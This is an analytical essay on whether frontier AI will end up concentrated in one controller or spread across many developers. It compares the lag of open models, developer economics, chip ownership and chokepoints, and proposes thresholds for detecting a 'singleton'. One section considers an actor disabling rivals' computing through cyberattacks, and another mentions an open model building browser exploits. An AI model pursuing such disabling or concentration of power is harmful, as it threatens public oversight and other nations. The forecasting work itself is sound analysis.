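*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched a major open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released a month after Aschenbrenner's essay, was 71 days behind. Other major releases were later 95 and 130 days behind, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026. By this measure, open models still trail closed ones but were no further behind at the end of this period than at the start.

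The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by December 3 Kimi was 93 days behind. Figures for the day of release therefore make open models look closer than they usually are. If a new open model arrived every 90 days, always 64 days behind, the average lag would be:

64 + 90 ÷ 2 = 109 days

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day of a period. For January to May 2026, the average was four months. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This test favors open models. If an open model had to have the higher score outright, the average would be six months.

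Kimi K2.6 shows the difference. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, so on scores alone it was at least five months behind. But its plausible range was 148 to 159, so under the looser test it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro and some newer models.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of Epoch's index that covers only hacking and related skills. The best open model in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public). It scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157 in March) and GPT-5.5 (162 in April). Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

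The British government found a similar lag in its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. The gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But in April 2026 two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and no open model had matched those jumps by the time the paper was published.

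The measured lag of open models also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Companies can tune a model to questions they have seen, and Epoch AI thinks developers of open models plausibly do this more aggressively.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag of open models |
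| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | General ability, on December 3, 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

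Raschka's figure of three months is the lowest because it comes from a general index, shortly after a strong release. It was reasonable for that week, but I would not use it as the normal gap. About four to eight months is more typical, depending on the task. All of these figures leave out models that companies haven't released.

A lag in months also doesn't measure what the trailing model can do. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published code for Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users. Without human help, it built attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, so a hacker with that model has little need for the best one.

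### The United States and China

The best open model, Kimi, is Chinese and the best closed model is American, so Raschka's 93-day gap between them is also an estimate of the gap between the two countries. If a closed Chinese model does better than Kimi, the gap between the countries is smaller. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost three months further back than Kimi.

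Other sources disagree about how much of a gap remains. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the performance gap had "effectively closed". But CAISI, the American government's testing center, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out.

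A lead can be small in score and still take months to close. Easy tests can also hide a large lead, because all good models score near the maximum. If one model gets 96 percent and another 94, the first might still be far ahead on harder questions. Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers, but had not held first place. Many of those votes concern everyday questions that either model can answer well.

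The gap between leading AI companies can change within weeks, depending on when they release models. Chinese companies released no flagship model for about three months after late July 2026, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released several. Then Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Artificial Analysis had expected the release of its weights to cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3 (佘, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 five days after the weights came out. By December 4, Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

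China appeared to have nearly caught up in early November, but in early December it appeared to have made no progress since the summer. Neither snapshot alone is much use for judging a forecast about a lasting lead.

### Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that AI improvements would tend to stay inside the project that made them. He thought AIs would work so differently that neither knowledge nor better code would transfer between them. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they usually do when a technology matures, and sharing to become easy.

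A 2023 review of the debate found Hanson clearly more accurate on this point. By then nearly all leading systems used one design, the transformer, and an improvement to it could help with speech, images and text. The reviewer also sided with Hanson on computing power, which Yudkowsky had expected to matter far less than algorithms. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. He did better on two other questions. He thought that AI would probably arrive before computer simulations of human brains, and he dismissed Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts that Hanson considered promising. Overall, the reviewer put Hanson a little ahead.

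Readers of the review disagreed. One would have decided the question about sharing in Yudkowsky's favor, because companies mostly train new models from scratch. Another thought Yudkowsky did better overall because his mistakes seemed easier to fix. A third wanted to wait before judging most of these questions, because both men expected the biggest changes to come later.

The dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson about sharing is partly about who does it. AI models rarely pass what they have learned directly to one another, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected. But the people who build them constantly share methods, and a company can train its model on a rival's answers. So far, rivals have benefited from one another's discoveries, which supports Hanson's view more than Yudkowsky's.

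His point about computing power is less helpful to critics of single-controller forecasts. If a desktop computer were enough, an unknown group in a basement could surprise the world, but thousands of other groups could also try. The best models need enormous data centers, so Yudkowsky was wrong about how a winner might emerge, but that same need concentrates the industry because only a few companies can compete.

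### Forecasts that AI would become a commodity

Other forecasters expected too little concentration. In May 2023, a Google engineer argued in a leaked memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", a lasting protection against competitors, because volunteers were improving free models quickly. More than three years later, the three companies with the highest-scoring models were Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents also predicted only about half of the leading AI companies' combined revenue, according to the AI Futures Project.

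State of AI, which publishes an annual report on the industry, made a bolder prediction in 2025, that a Chinese company would take first place on a major ranking of models. This had not happened when State of AI last updated its page on the prediction, though it described the remaining gap as roughly one release.

The commodity forecast was right about older abilities. AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which cost 28 cents. A 2025 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best models within a year.

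But many customers want models that can do more than last year's. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which keeps open models "in a state of perpetual catch-up". Open models also get more expensive as they approach the frontier. For example, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at the same price as GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5.

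"No durable leaders" is therefore half right. No company has stayed in first place for long, but the same few have stayed near the top. The market is concentrated at the model layer, though these companies do compete with one another.

### How much the misses prove

The three predictions by writers who expect a single winner all overestimated concentration, if one accepts the harsher reading of Aschenbrenner. If such errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, all three would overestimate it one time in eight. But the errors aren't independent, because each writer underestimated how quickly a discovery reaches competitors, so the record is closer to one miss than to three.

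Nobody has graded forecasts that AI power would be dispersed as carefully as forecasts that it would be concentrated. *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* attract reviewers because they are famous and specific, while most people who wrote in 2023 that AI would soon be a commodity gave no date or number to check. The lean toward concentration may partly reflect which forecasts people choose to score.

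There is a bigger problem with using these misses against a single controller. A close race before an intelligence explosion is compatible with a wide lead after it, so it is only weak evidence. Suppose someone gives a single controller a 20 percent chance, and thinks a race this close was 50 percent likely if a single controller is coming and 75 percent likely if not. The new probability is:

(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 14 percent

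That is a noticeable reduction, but someone who thought a close race equally likely in both cases would not change their estimate at all.

It is too early to test the prediction that a lead will widen. *AI 2027* placed the takeoff in 2027, but at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. It made that estimate in early 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the test may come sooner.

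## Signals that distinguish concentration from diffusion

Benchmark scores show how close the AI race is, but not whether it will stay close. That depends on causes such as the cost of staying at the frontier, the supply of chips and the law. Forecasters can watch at least eight such causes. Most affect market concentration, and only a few affect the chance of a singleton.

### How many developers the market can pay for

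When fixed costs are high, economists compare the size of a market with its minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a producer reaches the lowest unit cost. A rough version of that comparison for AI is:

most developers that can cover their costs = M ÷ F, rounded down

M is what all customers pay in a year beyond the cost of running the models, and F is what one developer must spend in a year to stay at the frontier. If M is $60 billion and F is $10 billion, the limit is six. If F then triples every year, the number depends on how fast M grows:

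| Yearly growth of M | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-fold | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2.5-fold | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3-fold | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3.5-fold | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Six is an upper limit because competing developers cut their prices, which shrinks M. Suppose a monopolist would earn a margin of $60 billion. In a standard textbook model, in which similar firms each choose how much to sell, each of n firms earns 4/(n + 1)² of the monopolist's margin. Three firms would each earn $15 billion, but four would each earn only $9.6 billion, which is less than F. If the products are identical and firms compete only on price, prices fall to the cost of running the models and at most one firm can survive.

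High fixed costs therefore tend to leave only one firm if products are interchangeable or costs grow faster than the market. A few firms tend to remain if products differ and the market grows at least as fast as costs. Many can survive if followers can copy frontier models cheaply and enough customers accept slightly older models. A bigger market doesn't always bring more firms, because the leaders may spend the extra revenue on outdoing one another, which raises F.

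In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Korinek and Vipra thought AI competition was close to a pure price war, with prices barely covering the cost of running the models. They compared it with the early years of digital platforms, when many companies lost money until a shake-out left one or a few. They didn't know whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

The market for advanced AI models can change quickly. An earlier version of their paper, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), predicted that a few companies would dominate the most advanced models. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, received 69 percent of spending on generative AI. By November 2024, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes an industry in which a few model makers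 supply many application developers, but its economic model assumes the small number of model makers instead of deriving it.

Figures for 2026 allow a crude estimate of M ÷ F. Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of the year, according to R&D World, or about $20 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August. If half of that remained after paying to run the models, it would cover two research budgets of Anthropic's size but not three. The one-half share is a guess based on Anthropic's second quarter, when it had $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Some of that computing may have gone to research, in which case the margin was higher.

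More than two developers are still competing, partly because Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising revenue and partly because investors cover other developers' losses. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*). But Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its planned share sale, and Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing.

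Costs are not clearly growing faster than revenue either. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. The two companies' combined revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026. Anthropic's third quarter disappointed some observers, but its revenue rose 45 percent in those three months, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year. Costs growing clearly faster than revenue for two years or more would point toward concentration.

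The price of a single training run is a poor substitute for F. Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, so the price has roughly doubled each year. But that price leaves out most research computing, which goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. For two smaller Chinese companies, in slightly later periods, they estimate 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

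Followers may be able to skip many of the leaders' experiments. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million. If followers save money by learning from the leaders, they should spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, so Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Still, staying a few months behind the frontier seems to cost a small fraction of what leading costs, so many companies could follow even if the market can support only two or three leaders.

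### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A developer without enough chips can't train a competitive model or serve many customers, so an actor that controlled most of the world's AI chips could limit everyone else. Measuring this control by who owns the chips gives different results from measuring it by who uses them.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google has the largest share, with around 25 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. If the other four have about equal shares and the remaining owners are small, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is roughly 1,200, which is moderately concentrated.

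Use was more dispersed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest frontier developers used in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column assumes that 16 million equivalents were working worldwide:

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
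| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

The five together used about 38 percent of the world total. The rest probably went to smaller developers, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robots. If new chips take six months to install instead of three, the world total was closer to 12 million and the five used about half of it.

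These shares could change quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's AI computing power and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. The result depends heavily on the difference in growth rates. If the two companies' computing power grew only 10 percent faster than the world's each year, they would have 32 percent after five years. Once they used most of the chips, they could grow only as fast as chip factories expanded, unless AI greatly accelerated the economy.

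A company could also concentrate computing power by reassigning what it already has. Google had roughly 4 million H100 equivalents in use at the end of 2025, but much of that served cloud customers, advertising and other products. If Google's managers had given all of it to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had more than twice as much as OpenAI. That would have wrecked much of Google's other business, so such a move is unlikely in an ordinary commercial race, but less unlikely if the managers thought the race was about to end.

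OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all develop their own models. It can't cancel 70 percent of its $630 billion in infrastructure contracts. But for this signal, its obligation to pay matters less than how easily its suppliers could cut it off. Anthropic has begun to reduce that risk by buying some of its own chips.

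### Suppliers that nobody can replace

A chokepoint is a supplier that everyone needs and nobody can replace soon. The time customers would need to build a substitute is a better measure of its power than its share of sales, though the share is easy to find. A chokepoint is a sign of concentration when the supplier sells to only one developer, or when a government decides who may buy.

In chip design, the signal has moved toward diffusion. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 estimate that Nvidia had 98 percent of the market for data-center graphics chips. The estimate excludes chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Google now does about three quarters of its AI computing on TPUs, which it designs itself. Broadcom, which helps make them, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.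 That was equal to an eighth of all the AI computing power in use worldwide nine months earlier.

Manufacturing hasn't dispersed in the same way. TSMC, using ASML's machines, still makes most advanced chips, whoever designs them. A second supplier able to make a fifth of the world's most advanced chips would be a clear sign of diffusion in manufacturing.

Contracts can also create chokepoints, and these chokepoints can disappear much faster than a company can build a factory. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and was developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI has since added Google and Amazon as cloud providers.

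Chip rental prices show how severe chokepoints are. They rose by about 30 percent in the spring of 2026, which favored companies that had already reserved capacity. By the end of the year, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates, which help latecomers.

### What last year's best model costs now

If anyone can soon run a model as good as last year's best, controlling the frontier gives less power over what people can do. The relevant measures are the lowest price and the smallest machine needed to match the best score from a year earlier on private tests.

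Falling prices, capable open-weight models and more efficient use of chips together point strongly to diffusion. OpenAI cut the output price of its GPT-4 models by 92 percent within 20 months of March 2023, or about 78 percent a year, while the models improved. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months, although Bogaart and colleagues note that the gap widened slightly between October 2025 and June 2026. *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

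The signal would indicate concentration if the best open models fell more than 18 months behind the leading models, or if matching last year's best model still took a large data center. But this signal matters less for armies and others that need to stay ahead of an opponent.

### Models that stay inside the company

A company can use a model for its own research before anyone else has access, and Korinek and Vipra think this could let a leader pull further ahead. Customers, competitors and governments may not notice the growing lead, because they see only what the company releases.

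The natural measurement is the number of months between when a developer's employees start regularly using a model and when an equally good one is released to the public. For GPT-4 the gap was at most about seven months, since OpenAI finished its initial training in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Competition tends to shorten the gap. As of November 2024, all four leading developers had released or updated their best model within the previous three months, and OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after losing first place.

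Nobody outside the companies knows the current release gap precisely. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. None of these is the release gap, but Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access to its internal data, and they could measure it.

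Concentration in one company requires the leader to hold its models back longer than its rivals do, and to have a model that remains clearly better than their internal ones. A long delay before release isn't enough evidence, because if three developers each hold a model back for six months, they may still be level with one another while the public falls behind all of them. Who gets early access also matters. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which was a modest commercial favor, but giving a single army the same access would be much more serious.

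### How much AI speeds up its own development

Automated research widens a lead only if it speeds up the leader more than its competitors, so the signal is the difference between companies' rates of progress, not the speedup at any one of them.

Suppose the leader is two months ahead, and AI then makes the leader twice as fast and the follower 1.5 times as fast. Over the next year, the leader makes what would have been 24 months of progress at the old pace and the follower makes 18, so the lead grows to eight months of old-pace progress. If AI makes both twice as fast, the lead stays at two months of old-pace progress, which the follower can now cover in one month.

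As of late 2026, this measurement is only half complete. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but no equally detailed estimate exists for OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's researchers are certainly using more AI. According to *Data Insights*, the value of their coding-agent use was doubling roughly every month in the autumn, but this measures research input rather than output.

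People also disagree about how much of Anthropic's speedup comes from AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI was responsible for less than half of it, not for the 80 percent that METR suggested. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

rate of software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

Doubling the rate takes 3.5 times as much labor, including work done by AI, if computing power stays the same, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. Tadepalli thinks much of the acceleration came from additional chips, since a company has good reason to buy more chips for its researchers when they become more productive.

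The source of the speedup matters for forecasts of a single winner. If chips account for half the speedup, a competitor with more chips can catch up with one with better AI researchers, and governments can slow a project by limiting its computing power. If AI labor accounts for nearly all of the speedup, the leader's advantage will be harder to see and copy.

FutureSearch has already used this signal in a forecast. In early 2026, its *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five developers on models, data, computing power, talent and automation of research. Google had the best average rank, but FutureSearch gave more weight to talent and automated research, expected the best feedback loop to decide the race, and picked Anthropic to lead at the end of the year. Anthropic did have the highest-scoring public model in November, but three companies were nearly tied at the start, so a random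 pick among them would have had a one-in-three chance of being right.

### Customers who can leave

A company can dominate with a merely adequate product if customers find it hard to leave or if it controls how they get AI. The best measure of this is how much spending moves to a competitor in the six months after it releases a clearly better model. If little moves, the market can stay concentrated long after the leader has lost its technical advantage.

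Korinek and Vipra expect network effects to be much weaker for AI models than for social networks, since a ChatGPT user gains little when other people join. But they expect inertia to help the leader. A flat monthly subscription discourages people from paying for several services, and Google and Microsoft can put their AI into the email and office software people already use. Companies also learn from their users' data, but Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that this can favor the follower if additional data soon becomes less useful. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans separates the markets for training data, for the data users feed into a model, and for the model's predictions, so a company could have power in one but not the others.

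So far customers have moved easily. OpenAI had a large early sales lead, yet by the end of July 2026 Anthropic reportedly had annualized revenue of $65 billion, against a little over $40 billion for OpenAI. The number of businesses spending more than $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 to 11,900 in about a year. Much of this growth was new demand, so it doesn't prove that existing customers switched. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that users disliked and to a strong rival from OpenAI, which suggests that Anthropic's customers can also leave easily.

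Switching AI providers may get harder as AI agents learn a company's procedures and gain access to its records. Common technical standards and the right to export an agent's memory would help customers leave. If the leading provider kept more than 70 percent of spending for two years while selling a worse product than its rivals, that would be strong evidence of lock-in.

### Who can give the orders

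Law can concentrate an industry faster than market forces can. A government could merge its AI companies, license only one of them, or stop foreign competitors from buying chips. It could also reduce concentration by forbidding exclusive contracts or forcing a monopolist to serve its competitors. The relevant signals are how many developers can legally operate at the frontier, how many countries can legally buy frontier hardware, and how many people must agree to direct a developer.

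In December 2026, the first count is still well above one. Most experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations thought that nationalizing frontier developers would lead to concentration, and no major power has done so. American export limits do divide the hardware market.

A small number of people control each company. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that its founders will largely run the company through a special class of share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. The trust takes over once enough founders have left. Mark Zuckerberg has long had a majority of the votes at Meta. Voting control matters little to the competition between companies, but if one of them won, it would determine whether a dozen people or several million shareholders could tell the winner what to do.

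A coordinated slowdown would be hard to classify as a sign of concentration or diffusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to pace frontier development, though Mowshowitz notes that the company won't do this alone. A binding agreement could stop a lead from widening, but it could also protect the existing leaders from newcomers, and someone would have to enforce it.

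### Testing the signals on three older industries

A forecaster using these signals in the past would have done no better than chance. The table compares what each signal would probably have indicated in three industries with what happened. Ownership of computers had spread by 1985, utilities had taken over most electricity generation by 1930, and a few companies led the main internet services by 2015.

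| Signal | Computing, 1965 | Electricity, 1900 | Internet, 1995 | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient scale compared with the market | Concentration (wrong): large machines did more per dollar | Concentration (right): large engines burned less coal | Diffusion (wrong): websites were cheap | 1 of 3 |
| Ownership of capacity | Diffusion (right): many firms had computers | Diffusion (wrong): private plants were growing faster | Diffusion (wrong): many organizations ran servers | 1 of 3 |
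| Chokepoints | Concentration (wrong): IBM dominated | Concentration (right): few firms made large generators | Concentration (right): Microsoft controlled the desktop | 2 of 3 |
| Price of older capability | Diffusion (right): computing was getting much cheaper | Concentration (right): small plants stayed expensive to run | Diffusion (wrong): publishing was almost free | 2 of 3 |
| Products kept from customers | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | Little sign of it | No test |
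| Technology that speeds up its own development | Weak and widely shared | Weak | Weak and widely shared | No test |
| Switching costs and distribution | Concentration (wrong): programs ran on one type of machine | Concentration (right): wires were costly to duplicate | Diffusion (wrong): people could easily visit another site | 1 of 3 |
| Legal control | Diffusion (right): settlements restrained IBM and AT&T | Unclear: states had not yet begun to grant regional monopolies | Diffusion (wrong): almost anyone could start a service | 1 of 2 |

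Eight of the 17 predictions were right. A forecaster who followed the majority of signals in each column would have been right about electricity, wrong about the internet, and undecided about computing.

Efficient scale and current ownership most clearly fail to distinguish concentration from diffusion. Both describe current technology, and in each industry the technology or the customers changed. In 1965, the useful comparison was between a large computer plus a telephone line and a small computer on the premises. Even the trend in ownership was misleading, because utilities' share of generating capacity fell for eight years before they came to own most of it. By comparison, the rise in the largest cloud companies' share of AI chips, from 63 to 71 percent, covers less than two years.

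Switching costs didn't predict the internet's concentration because social networks, which are hard to leave, were still rare. Law didn't predict it either, because a company can gain a commercial monopoly without a legal one.

The chokepoint signal's record overstates its usefulness. It correctly pointed to concentration in both electricity and online services, but to the wrong company each time. General Electric sold turbines to the utilities but didn't become the national utility, and Microsoft's hold on the desktop didn't let it win search or social networking. The price of older capability looks like the most useful of the eight signals for market forecasts, because it explains why computers spread and generators didn't. It failed for publishing because cheaper publishing didn't make an audience cheap to reach.

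Even two correct answers out of three are weak evidence, since coin flips would do at least that well half the time. Anyone who fills in the table today also knows the outcomes and may be tempted to interpret the signals to fit them. The exercise is better at exposing weak signals than at confirming good ones. The two signals most relevant to an intelligence explosion, withheld capability and self-accelerating research, have no track record, because neither was strong in any of the three industries.

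### Signals that bear on a singleton

All eight signals could point to market concentration without a singleton coming any closer. Korinek and Vipra describe how the two might connect. If AI could do any work that people do, its market would be the entire economy, and a company that controlled it could gain unprecedented power beyond business. Short of that, three developments would be much better evidence than any market share:

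- The leader's advantage widens as AI takes over research.
- The leader keeps its best capability from everyone else, including its own government or the other branches of it.
- One actor becomes able to disable its rivals and stop them from recovering.

A widening lead, the withholding of the best models, and the ability to sabotage other projects would together remove the main ways others could catch up or resist. Each is less alarming alone. If a company's lead is widening but it sells its best model immediately, it also strengthens its customers, including other companies and governments. A company that withholds a model no better than its rivals' mostly loses sales. A state that can sabotage other projects but isn't ahead of them can expect sabotage in return.

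The ability to disable rivals is the hardest to measure. One useful measure is how much of the rest of the world's frontier computing one actor could stop within a month, for example through a cyberattack, a halt to chip supplies or a legal order, and how long the victims would need to restore it. By this test, the American government comes closest today. It could order the leading American companies to stop but couldn't give the same order in China. No AI company comes near it. Google could stop renting computing power to Anthropic, but Anthropic has several other suppliers. An actor that could shut down every rival AI project would still face other countries' nuclear weapons.

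### Thresholds

These thresholds are judgments, not estimates from past data. A reading should count only if it lasts at least a year, because a single product release can change most readings for a few weeks.

| Signal | Late 2026 | Toward concentration | Toward diffusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers the market can pay for (M ÷ F) | Roughly 2 or 3, without outside money | Below 2 | Above 8 |
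| Share of AI computing used by the top two developers | About 21% at the end of 2025 | Above 50% | Below 10% |
| Chokepoints | Main suppliers sell to several developers | One supplies a single developer | A second source makes a fifth of the most advanced chips |
| Time until open models match the frontier | Usually 4 to 8 months | More than 18 months | Less than 3 months, on private tests too |
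| Internal models ahead of released ones | Unknown | More than 12 months, at the leader only | Less than 3 months everywhere |
| Leader's rate of progress compared with its nearest rival's | Unknown | 1.5 times as fast or more | About equal, though AI does most of the research |
| Customers' ability to switch | High so far | The leader keeps 70% of sales with a worse product | A better product takes a fifth of sales in six months |
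| Legal control | Several independent developers | A government merges them or licenses only one | Binding rules give rivals access to models and chips |

For a singleton, the rows on internal models and relative progress deserve most of the weight, along with any evidence that one actor can disable the others. Suppose a forecaster gives a singleton a 10 percent chance and then learns that the leader has progressed 1.5 times as fast as its nearest rival for a year. If that is four times as likely in a world heading for a singleton as in one that isn't, the estimate should rise to:

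(0.1 × 4) ÷ (0.1 × 4 + 0.9) = 31 percent

Suppose the forecaster learns instead that AI does most of the research at several companies and none has pulled ahead. If this is four times as likely when no singleton is on the way, the estimate should fall from 10 percent to about 3 percent. Crossing the threshold for computing power or sales should change the estimate much less, perhaps multiplying the odds by 1.5, which would raise it from 10 percent to 14 percent.

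Forecasters shouldn't multiply these factors as if they were independent. A company that suddenly gets much better at automated research will probably also gain revenue, buy more chips and have more reason to keep its best model private.
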